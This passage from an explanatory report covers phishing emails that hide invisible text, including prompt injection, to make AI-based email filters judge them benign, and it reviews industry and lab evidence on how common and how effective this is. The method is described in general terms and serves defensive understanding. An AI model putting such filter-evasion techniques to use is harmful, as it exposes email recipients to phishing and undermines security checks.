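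Phishers sometimes hide text that contains no instructions. IT Brew, a technology news site, reports on phishing emails with passages about sportswear and a love story in a font too small for people to see. The phishers were apparently trying to make the message look harmless overall. Adding benign features is an old tactic, which Liang and colleagues used against Chrome's filter in 2016. Wescott, whom the site interviewed, had seen "a few dozen" different examples in one week but said, "We did not see it work."

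The best recent figures come from companies that sell email security, so they call for some caution. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026), who work for one such company, Sublime Security, report that almost all the prompt injection they see in real email is an attempt to get a message classified as benign. Sublime Security describes injection against AI agents that manage a person's mailbox as mostly proof of concept, because few people use such agents yet.

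CyberMaterial, a newsletter that draws on Sublime's research, reports that these attacks make up less than 1 per cent of observed email traffic. This is only an upper limit, and 1 per cent of all email would still be a very large number of messages.

None of these reports shows how often hidden text changes a filter's verdict. Koide and colleagues showed in the laboratory that hidden text can change a verdict, but they used web pages, not emails. Hidden text may become common even if it seldom works, because it takes almost no effort to copy into a message and doesn't make recipients suspicious, since they can't see it.

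Security companies can also count only the messages they recognise. An email would be missing from Sublime's figures if its hidden text fooled the filter and no recipient reported it, just as pages with confidently benign scores were missing from the 2022 sample.
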